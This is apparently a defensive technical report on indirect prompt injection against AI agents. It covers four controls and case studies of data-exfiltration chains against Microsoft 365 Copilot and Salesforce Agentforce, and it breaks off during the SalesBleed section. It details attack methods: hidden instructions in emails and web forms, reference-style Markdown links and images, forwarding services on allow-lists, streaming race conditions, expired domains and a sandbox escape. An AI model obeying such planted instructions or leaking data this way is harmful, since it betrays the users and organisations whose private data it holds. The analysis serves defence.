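# Controls that block the route from untrusted input to sensitive actions in AI agents

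## How untrusted text reaches a sensitive action, and where four controls act

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as read mail, fetch web pages, search files or run commands. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and its arguments (such as a recipient, a file name or a web address). An ordinary program outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues.

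Strangers wrote much of the text that those calls return. Untrusted input is any content that someone other than the agent's user or operator may have written. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in that content so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. It is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot. It was still a problem in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails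 written to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which put the visitor's text in a slot that the database engine never executes. A language model has no such slot. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line asking for approval, the model processes both the recruiter's request and the hidden line as text to continue from.

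Four controls limit what an attacker gains when an injection works: least-privilege tool scopes, allow-lists, confirmation steps and output filters. The effect of each is easiest to see in a single attack.

### One hostile email

Suppose an assistant has four tools, which let it read its user's inbox, search the user's private files, fetch web pages and send mail. Every morning the user asks it to summarize the unread messages. One of today's is from a stranger and looks like a question about an invoice. The stranger has added a paragraph below the question, in white letters on a white background, instructing AI assistants to find the company's salary file and send its contents to an outside address.

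1. The message lands in the inbox. The stranger needs no password for this, only the user's email address.
2. The user asks for the summary and the agent calls the inbox tool. The program returns the text of every unread message, hidden paragraph included.
3. The program joins that text to the user's request in one long sequence, and the model follows the paragraph. This doesn't happen every time: the same message may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday.
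4. The agent calls the file-search tool, and the salary figures enter the same sequence.
5. The agent writes the figures into something that can leave. This could be a send-mail call with the stranger as recipient, a web-fetch call with the figures spelled out inside the web address, or the reply to the user, with a link or an image in it.
6. The program runs the call, or the user's browser displays the reply, and the stranger has the figures.

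This chain is the data path. It ends in a sensitive action, meaning a tool call or output that can disclose private data, change records, spend money or destroy something. Here the action is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. The user had allowed the agent to make each call in the chain, so ordinary access checks on the user's account don't catch the exfiltration.

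A least-privilege tool scope gives the agent only the tools, data and argument values its task needs. Summarising mail needs only the inbox tool. Removing file search breaks the path at step 4, and removing send-mail and web-fetch closes two of the three exits at step 5. But the assistant then can't send Anna the figures she asked for until someone widens the scope.

An allow-list specifies the permitted destinations, tools or commands, and the program refuses everything else. It acts between steps 5 and 6. If the send-mail tool accepts only colleagues' addresses, the call to email the stranger fails even if the model follows the hidden paragraph. Scopes and allow-lists overlap (a send tool with three fixed recipients is both), but a scope is set for each task, while an allow-list usually stays the same across tasks.

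A confirmation step sits at the same point. The program pauses until a person, or another program standing in for one, approves the call. A fixed rule may not distinguish sending the salary file to an outside accountant from sending it to a thief, but a person who knows what they asked for can, provided they read the approval request.

An output filter removes or blocks dangerous content in the agent's output before it takes effect. In the example, it would strip outside links and images from the reply. A filter that checks only the reply will miss the send-mail call, so the filter has to cover the output channel the attacker uses.

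Developers can put these checks in a runtime monitor, which is trusted code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. The hidden paragraph can change what the model requests but not the monitor's list, unless the agent has a tool that writes to it.

Data theft is only one possible outcome. Microsoft (2025) also describes agents that send phishing links to the user's colleagues and agents that run an attacker's commands with the user's permissions. The phishing messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. An attacker whose email gets the agent to delete the inbox doesn't need a way to send data out.

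### How an image carries data out

The exit through the reply is the least obvious of the three, because it involves no tool call and the user only has to read the reply. Many chat applications render formatting in the model's text, which lets the model include an image by giving its web address. To show the image, the user's browser sends a request to the server named in the address. The address can hold arbitrary text in its path, in the parameters at its end or in the first part of the domain name. If the model has put the salary figures there, the browser's request delivers them to the attacker's server. The server can return a blank image or nothing, since its log already has the data. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

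Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, calls this Markdown exfiltration, after the formatting language, and suggests either not displaying images or restricting the domains they may come from. A web page can restrict the domains with a Content Security Policy, which the server sends with the page to tell the browser where it may load images and other content from. Before each request, the browser checks the address against the list of allowed domains for that type of content (`img-src` for images). If there is no match, the browser blocks the request before it reaches the attacker's server. This allow-list is enforced at step 6 by software that the model doesn't control.

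Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the draft standard for browsers, a policy is only as strong against exfiltration as its loosest list of permitted sources. If a developer forbids everything by default but permits images from anywhere, data can leave through image requests. If a developer restricts images, fonts and scripts but sets no default, requests that have no list of their own still pass, such as those a browser makes to load a page in advance. An entry can also cover every subdomain of a domain, in which case a single poorly secured server among hundreds can let data out. An over-broad entry of this kind contributed to one of the leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

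W3C recommends the policy as an additional layer, not as a first line of defence. For agents, the policy is also limited because it governs only what the browser loads for the page. It can't block a send-mail call that runs on the company's own server, because that call never passes through the browser, and its image list doesn't affect links the user clicks.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

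The AI industry invented none of the four controls. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for machines that many people share, and several describe these controls quite closely. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose, they write, is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle already assumes that something will go wrong. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, a warning that applies directly to an agent whose user once pressed "always allow".

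Saltzer and Schroeder argue for allow-lists under the principle of fail-safe defaults. Their reason is that if a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user complains and the designer fixes it, but if the designer forgets to forbid something harmful, the system allows it and nobody may notice. They also ask for psychological acceptability, which means protection should be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. Confirmation steps depend on this more than the other three controls do. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

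Least privilege limits how much authority a program has. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) uses a "nearly true" story to show what can happen when a program has authority from two sources at once. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, the compiler (a program that translates users' code) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

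Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority to write the user's output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it could not indicate which it was using for a given write. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Patches also complicated the conditions for opening a file, which took fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them out. He preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each name a file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own ticket and the debugging output with a ticket from the user. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the debugging output to it.

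The assistant in the example is a deputy of this kind, because it has the user's authority over files and mail and a stranger's text among its instructions. Hardy's remedy only partly applies to it. His compiler could keep two tickets apart because its programmers had decided in advance which one each line of code would use. An agent decides based on the text it reads, and the stranger wrote some of that text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and thinks engineers can fix the classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from this one. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Nobody would give a random correspondent access to the salary file and the send-mail tool, so an agent reading that correspondent's email shouldn't have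 them either. The rule is very safe, but it would also prevent much of what people want an email assistant to do.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two shorter formulas are meant to identify the dangerous combinations more narrowly. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. The assistant with the inbox has all three, and the inbox alone supplies two, since it contains both private mail and messages from strangers. Willison lists fourteen cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking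 the route for sending data out, which left the model as easy to trick as before. This is some evidence that external communication is the easiest of the three to give up.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 31, 2025) draws on both the trifecta and a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. The rule covers three properties of an agent: it can (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these within one session, that is, before it restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously, and at a minimum needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

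Meta works through an email assistant much like the one above. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the hostile message never reaches the model. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no data worth stealing. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. In this report's terms, the second version uses a strict tool scope, and the third uses an allow-list or a confirmation step.

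The main difference is in the third property. Willison's covers only communication, and he says the trifecta is about stolen data. An agent whose tools can do damage without leaking anything has, in his words, "a whole other set of problems". Meta's C includes any change of state, so the Rule of Two covers the email that empties the inbox, which the trifecta leaves out. Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session. It may browse the open web first, then access internal systems once outside communication is permanently switched off. Meta accepts all three properties under supervision, whereas Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three together.

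The Rule of Two has a weakness in the pairing of A and C. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things, but has no access to anything "sensitive", satisfies the rule. Whether it is safe depends on what the developer counted as sensitive. For example, an injected instruction could make the agent deface a public website, even though the site contains no private data. The rule works if B covers every system whose alteration would matter, but listing those systems then takes most of the effort. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for example when a user blindly clicks through a warning.

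### Preventing injections and limiting their effect

So far we have assumed that the model has already followed the stranger's instructions. Other defences are meant to stop that from happening, at step 3. Microsoft uses several of these, including Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The program puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes all of it. Another is Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injections to flag suspicious text before the model acts on it.

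Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic because they make attacks less likely to work but may miss some. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the model is unpredictable. For example, no injected text can make an agent send mail if it has no tool for sending it. The guarantee covers only that route. An agent with other tools can in principle still leak data one bit at a time, by making or not making a call whose effect the attacker can observe.

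Willison considers 99% detection a failing grade in security, and the arithmetic supports this. If an attacker sends a hundred different injections and each has an independent 1% chance of evading the detector, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers also adjust each attempt to what they learned from the last, and such adaptive attacks have defeated published defences. Injections have no fixed phrase that a detector could look for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, using plausible stories that also deceive people. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already conceded that such attacks on AI browsers, including its own ChatGPT Atlas, may never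 be fully solved.

Detection is still worth having because it makes attacks harder, but it is not reliable enough to protect a salary file on its own. Microsoft designs its products on the assumption that some injections will succeed. It limits their effect first through permissions on data, then by blocking known ways for data to leave, and finally by requiring the user's explicit consent for whatever risk remains. In Outlook, for instance, Copilot can draft a message but the user has to send it. Separate guidance from Microsoft adds that an agent's privileges should be few and short-lived, and describes the person who verifies a risky action as the last line of defence.

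Of the four controls, only tool scopes and allow-lists are always deterministic. They are fixed rules, and their failures come from what the rules permit. An output filter can be a fixed rule or a classifier. A confirmation step relies on a person or a model, and either can make a mistake.

### Measuring failure

Three rates matter for the controls that can make mistakes. The first is the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. It measures the whole data path, so if the model follows 20% of injections and a check misses 10% of the resulting harmful calls, the rate is 2%, provided the two failures are independent. An attacker who writes one text to get past both will succeed more often. The rate also depends on which injections the testers tried.

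The other two rates describe a single check. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Their denominators differ, which matters when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 tool calls are harmful, a check with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% stops 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false, so a person reviewing them will mostly see calls that should have gone through.

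## How Microsoft 365 Copilot filters its output

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. When someone asks a question, Copilot looks for relevant passages in their mailbox, their Teams chats and the files they can open in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage services. It then adds those passages to the model's input along with the question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may retrieve a hostile email for a question about something else, so the email can reach the model even if the user never opens it.

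The assistant in the earlier example had three exits for stolen data. In early 2025 Copilot had only the reply. It could reach only the organisation's own resources, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that it couldn't send email by itself. Microsoft had put three layers between an incoming email and a leak through the reply:

1. A classifier checks incoming text for injections before the model receives it. Microsoft calls these attacks XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack.
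2. An output filter removes links to outside addresses from the answer before the user can click on them.
3. A Content Security Policy on Copilot's web page gives the browser a list of domains from which it may load images.

Copilot also names the documents it used for an answer, so a user might notice that an answer about salaries drew on a stranger's email. The classifier is probabilistic, while the link filter and the image list apply fixed rules. Researchers have since published five chains of flaws that got data out despite these controls.

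### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported the first chain to Microsoft in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack that starts with one long email covering many ordinary office topics. The length helps if the search step indexes long messages in pieces, because each piece can match a different question. Aim calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything, but someone still has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the user in Aim's demonstration video asks about a subject that the email mentions.

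The classifier missed the email because Aim had addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, given how much injections vary in topic, tone and language. More examples would probably help, but only up to a point, because an email's wording may not show that it is an attack. A request to gather project details that is harmless when a colleague reads it becomes an attack when a model with access to private files carries it out.

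Once the model followed the instructions, it wrote an answer that included a link to the attacker's server, with private data in the address. The output filter should have removed this link, but it recognised only the common Markdown form, in which the address comes straight after the link's text. In Markdown's reference form, the text carries only a label, and the address appears elsewhere beside the same label, like a footnote. The software that displayed the answer recognised both forms, so a reference-style link passed through the filter and appeared as a working link. Willison (2025) gives Microsoft some credit for limiting ordinary links to approved internal targets, and thinks the company forgot the lesser-known form.

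So far the attack needed a click. Markdown images have the same two forms as links, and the filter missed the same one, so an image would have leaked the data automatically. But the third layer stopped this. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

The list that Ravia prints has 29 different entries, nearly all for Microsoft's own services, and 11 of them cover every subdomain of a domain. Aim's researchers looked for a server on the list that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found a SharePoint function that did so, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that needed nothing from the user. It retrieves and stores outside images to show previews of shared links. In the final version of the attack, the browser loaded an image from this service, and the request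 made the service fetch the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

SC Media's description of the Teams service as a proxy fits better than Willison's term, open redirect. The service made the second request from its own server, where the browser's policy has no effect. A redirect would have sent the browser to the second address, and the browser would have checked that address against the list and refused to load it.

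Copilot's source citations also failed as a safeguard. The email told its "recipient" not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and the model left it out of the answer. A safeguard that relies on the model to report where its instructions came from won't work once the model is following the attacker's instructions.

Microsoft made the first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, according to Reddy and Gujral. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft began stripping reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Ravia writes that before the fix, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft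 said nobody had exploited it.

### SearchLeak

The second chain, CVE-2026-42824, became public in June 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis found it in Copilot's Enterprise Search, a version that searches company data and doesn't chat. The attacker put instructions in a search query contained in a link. When a user clicked the link, Enterprise Search passed the query to the model, which followed the instructions as though the user had typed them. The link went to a genuine Microsoft domain, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it.

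Taler had already used this technique against the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft received that finding in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the technique also worked on the business version, which is supposed to have extra protections.

In the demonstration, Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the URL of an image. Subject lines often contain login codes. Copilot could also search the user's calendar and files.

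The attack used an image written in HTML, the markup language of web pages. Microsoft's output filter had a rule for such images, and Cyber Security News lists HTML image injection among the methods that Microsoft blocks deterministically. The filter wrapped Copilot's answer in a code block, which makes a browser display markup as plain text. But Copilot shows its answer as the model writes it, and the filter added the code block only after the model had finished. By then the browser had already processed the image markup and sent the request. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

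The image list should still have blocked the request, but this time the forwarding server belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The list that Ravia printed in 2025 already included Bing and all its subdomains. Bing's search-by-image feature takes the address of a picture, and its servers fetch the picture to analyse it. Anyone who had read about EchoLeak could have asked which other listed services fetch outside addresses, and Microsoft was best placed to find out.

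Microsoft fixed SearchLeak before the details came out. Taler describes a demonstration and mentions no attacks on customers. He reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) says Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the user has to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, assuming the attack needs no action from the user, which doesn't match Taler's description.

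### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 they published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more zero-click chains. All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data leaves. Microsoft's defences against injection stopped none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

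| Exit | What sends the data out | Number | Date of fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in the answer | Bing's servers | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| A document that Copilot creates | Microsoft's background processing of files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot runs | The code itself | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The image chain resembles SearchLeak. Antipov (2026) points out in the Russian report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") that SearchLeak used a similar Bing channel but needed a click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so data could still leave through Bing weeks after that fix. The new fix came 87 to 109 days after Cato's report.

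Unlike EchoLeak, the document chain relies on Copilot's new ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The injected instructions made Copilot save a file containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's servers process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, and they contacted the address while doing so. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the user never opened the file. The image list couldn't have blocked the request, because no browser made it.

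The third chain went through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from everything else. Antipov notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees no network traffic in or out. Cato's researchers got around the isolation and had the code send data straight to an outside server. The control that failed was a least-privilege scope. Such limits are deterministic, but they only help if the software enforces them as documented. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) warns developers about this risk. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6 (raised from 7.4), and fixed it within 28 to 50 days of the report. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

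Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers.

### The filter has to match the display

EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past the output filter for related reasons, which are easier to see with a little notation. Suppose the model writes a text *t*, and the filter turns it into *F(t)*. Let *R(x)* be the set of addresses that the display contacts when it shows a text *x*, and let *A* be the set of permitted addresses. The filter does its job if

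*R(F(t)) ⊆ A* for every text *t* that the model could write.

The filter must ensure that the display contacts only permitted addresses, whatever the model writes. Microsoft's link filter did this for links in the common form but not for reference-style links. Testing it on a thousand typical answers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they rarely contain reference-style links. An attacker can influence what the model writes and will look for unusual cases that the filter misses.

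Streaming makes the condition stricter because the display shows a series of partial texts *s₁*, *s₂*, and so on up to the finished answer *sₙ*, and *R(sᵢ) ⊆ A* must hold for every *i*. In SearchLeak, only the finished answer was safe. If any partial text is unsafe, a safe finished answer doesn't help, because the browser can't take back a request it has already sent.

A developer could hold back the whole answer until the filter has finished. This is simple and avoids timing problems, but users would see a blank screen while a long answer is generated. Filtering each piece as it arrives is faster but easier to get wrong, because a link can be split across two pieces, and the address of a reference-style link may come several paragraphs after its label. Taler recommends cleaning the output when it is displayed. The display software already has to identify links and images, so it can check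 each address just before using it. This also avoids the risk that a separate filter interprets the text differently from the display software. It seems the best of the three options, although it requires control over the display software.

That last requirement is hard to meet when an agent's output appears in several places. The chat window, the inbox and the program that processes new files each have their own *R*, and a filter that is right for one may be wrong for another. Willison (2026) describes an example from May 2026 in Copilot Cowork, a related Microsoft product. The agent could email its own user without approval. Although the user already had access to the data, these emails could leak it to others because they could contain outside images, which loaded when the user opened the message. OneDrive can also create download links that work without a login, so an image request containing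 one of those links would expose a whole file.

### A permitted service that forwards requests

The browser checks only the destination of its own request. If a server on the allowlist fetches any address it receives, the list in effect permits every destination that server can reach. A single such entry has this effect, however carefully the developer chose the others. Tricking a server into making a request is called server-side request forgery, and Taler points out that web developers have known about it for more than a decade.

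Link previews and image search are useful features that have to fetch outside addresses to work, and it's reasonable for Copilot's page to show images from Teams and Bing. The danger comes from combining these features with that permission, much as Hardy's compiler was correct until someone gave it one more permission. Nobody had to be obviously careless for this to happen, and the people who run a preview service may not know which other products list their domain.

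Taler advises security teams to review their lists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. That is a lot of work for a list like Copilot's. An entry that covers every subdomain also covers future services, so a review can be out of date as soon as another team launches one. Narrower entries would make the review more manageable. The policy format allows an entry to specify an exact server and even a path on it, so a developer can permit only the folder that holds the product icons. Narrower entries would also have excluded the Teams preview service unless someone had added it deliberately. They wouldn't stop a listed domain from expiring and passing to a stranger, as one of Salesforce's did.

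### What the layers stopped

Each layer stopped the simple version of the attack it was meant for. Reddy and Gujral expect that the classifier would have flagged an email that openly ordered Copilot to ignore its instructions. The filter removed ordinary outside links, and the image list blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. As a result, Aim's researchers had to combine several bypasses, and Ravia describes the search for a usable forwarding service as tedious. Taler likewise says SearchLeak needed all three of its flaws.

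Microsoft can break an attack chain that requires several weaknesses by fixing any one of them, but the others remain available for the next chain. The repeated use of Bing suggests that something like this happened, though Microsoft hasn't published enough about its fixes to be sure.

The effort of finding a bypass is also becoming a weaker deterrent, because attackers can use AI agents to help find one. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to find the ReLeak flaws. The researchers directed the agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

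Nobody knows of a real attack using EchoLeak, but this is fairly weak evidence that none took place, because a victim would have had little to notice. Copilot's answer didn't mention the hostile email, the failed image would have looked like an ordinary broken one, and the request to the attacker's server could come from a Microsoft machine. Any assurance that no attack took place therefore depends mostly on what Microsoft could see in its own records.

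### The proposed remedies

Reddy and Gujral propose a long list of defences and, in a table, rate eight of them against six steps of EchoLeak. The ratings are based on reasoning, not measurements. Reddy and Gujral refer to "our tests" in one sentence, but they also state that they ran no experiments, and they label the table theoretical in its caption. Some of the ratings seem inconsistent with the text.

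Reddy and Gujral's most promising proposal is to control which sources the model may combine. Copilot would answer from internal material by default and use outside messages only when the user asks for them. They write that EchoLeak then "fails by design", yet their table marks the same measure as failing against zero-click exfiltration. The table seems to be wrong, because the later steps can't happen if the hostile email never enters the model's input. For the same reason, the default would have stopped all three ReLeak chains, regardless of how the data was sent out. It wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak, where the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own query.

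Ravia reaches a similar view from the attacker's perspective. He calls EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Willison doesn't think the pattern is new or needs its own term, since models have never been able to account for a text's source. They disagree more about the name than about the problem, which separating the sources addresses directly.

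Never letting Copilot use outside mail and internal files together would make it much less useful to anyone who deals with people outside the company. For example, answering "What has the client said about the delay, and does our contract cover it?" requires both. But if users can permit the combination whenever they want, the attack works again for those questions.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend a stricter image policy that bans entries covering all subdomains and allows only first-party domains (the company's own). The ban would have helped, but the first-party rule wouldn't have, because Teams and Bing both belong to Microsoft. They list a strict policy in their table as closing the forwarding gap, but that is true only if someone has checked that no allowed server forwards requests.

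A signed image proxy addresses that gap better. All images go through one server, which fetches an address only if it has a valid, short-lived cryptographic signature that covers the path. The model can't produce a signature, so the server rejects any address the model composes on an attacker's instructions. But this works only if the signing program accepts only images from known sources and doesn't sign whatever appears in the model's answer. The proxy also covers only images, so files and code need their own outbound limits, enforced on the servers that process them.

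Another proposal is an output gate that lets through only a safe subset of Markdown. According to the table, the gate fails against images that load automatically, but the text suggests that it could remove all images. Removing them before the output is displayed would close the image route in the chat window.

Reddy and Gujral also propose asking the user to approve outside requests, with a question naming the domain Copilot would contact. In EchoLeak that domain would have been a Microsoft one, and most people would reasonably have said yes. To be useful, the question would have to show the final destination, so the program would have to recognise the forwarding service and extract the address inside the request. It could then refuse the request without asking the user.

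## How Salesforce Agentforce restricts links to trusted domains

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Agentforce is its platform for AI agents that read those records, draft messages and take actions. In September 2025, Salesforce began removing web addresses from its agents' output unless they were on an allow-list. It did so after researchers had stolen data through an expired entry on an older list. A year later, other researchers published a way to bypass the new list.

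Both attacks started with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that lets a company put a form on its public website. Whatever a visitor types into the form is saved in the CRM as a lead, or possible customer. Anyone can fill in the form, so these records are untrusted input, but they are stored in the same database as records that employees wrote.

### ForcedLeak

The security company Noma found the first attack and named it ForcedLeak. According to Noma's report (reposted in full in Nytro, 2025, *ForcedLeak*), the researchers first looked for a form field long enough to hold instructions. They chose the description field, which takes 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields take 40 to 80 each. Then, posing as an employee, they asked the agent to look up the lead, answer its questions and draft a reply. The agent did so but also followed the planted instructions, collecting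 the email addresses of other leads and putting them in an image URL.

The Content Security Policy on Salesforce's page should have blocked that image. Its list of allowed image sources had 22 domain entries, 15 of which covered every subdomain. But one listed domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. Because the domain was still on the list, the browser requested the image, and the researchers' server logged the email addresses.

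The holder of a domain name registers it for a fixed period, and if they don't renew, someone else can eventually register it. The browser checks only whether a domain's name is on the allow-list, so Salesforce's policy still allowed a domain that the company no longer controlled.

The purchase may have been unnecessary, because the list also covered every subdomain of Amazon's cloud-hosting domain. Amazon gives addresses there to anyone who rents storage, so an attacker with an ordinary cloud account could probably have received the data at one of them.

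Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. It scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Salesforce had exposed all of them by letting one domain registration lapse. The repair was easy because the list was central, so customers didn't each have to find the bad entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce took back control of the domain. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) adds that the company first audited and corrected the image list, then introduced a second control called Trusted URLs.

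### Trusted URLs

Correcting the image list does not restrict links. An employee who clicked a link in the agent's answer could still have sent the same data to any server or landed on a fake login page. Trusted URLs covers both links and images. According to the trade publication Salesforce Ben, its enforcement began on 8 September 2025, 42 days after Noma's report. It applies to Agentforce and to Einstein, Salesforce's other set of generative AI features.

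PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how the control works in the Agentforce chat window:

1. The model writes its answer.
2. Before the answer appears, a program looks for web addresses in it, including addresses inside HTML markup and style rules.
3. The program compares each address with the organisation's list of trusted ones.
4. It replaces every address that isn't on the list with the fixed text "URL_REDACTED", and the chat window displays the result.

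This control combines an output filter with an allow-list. An image with an untrusted address never loads, so it can't carry data out. A phishing link becomes plain text that the employee can't click. PromptArmor also credits the control with stopping fake login screens drawn over the chat, because the attacker's content has no address to load from. That reasoning is incomplete, since injected markup might draw the screen without loading anything. But the screen would still need an address to send the passwords to, and the filter should remove that address too.

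Each customer's administrators maintain the list of outside domains their agents need. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that they had to add every such domain or face disruption. On the same settings page, they choose what the browser may load from each domain. PromptArmor advises against allowing images unless the site has to supply them. A domain trusted only for links can still receive stolen data, but only if someone clicks a link.

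PromptArmor also warns against wildcard entries that include sites where strangers can publish. Entries without wildcards can have the same weakness. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators who have connected Google Drive to add their source as a trusted address, and its example is all of docs.google.com. Anyone with a Google account can publish a document or form there, so a link to an attacker's form would pass the check. Exact addresses, which OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, would be narrower, but listing every file in a company's Drive by hand would be impractical.

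Data can also leak without a web address. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to draft a reply to the lead, and in a real attack the lead's email address would belong to the attacker. If the agent put stolen data in the body of the draft, there would be no web address to redact, and the employee would send the data to the attacker along with the reply.

Redaction also doesn't cover tool calls, so Salesforce relied on confirmation steps for these. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company began requiring a person's approval for ten actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and changing a customer's contact details. Salesforce told customers to expect more frequent approval requests and advised them to add the same requirement to sensitive actions they had built themselves.

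OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that by April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, had found that attackers could still use public forms to extract company data from Agentforce, and that Microsoft's Copilot Studio had the same weakness. Both vendors issued patches.

### SalesBleed

On 1 June 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, reported three more flaws in Agentforce, which it published on 24 September as SalesBleed. The attack again began with a lead record that an employee later asked the agent to process. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM"), points out that the record stays in the database, so every new request about the lead gives the injection another chance. This helps an attacker whose injection often fails.

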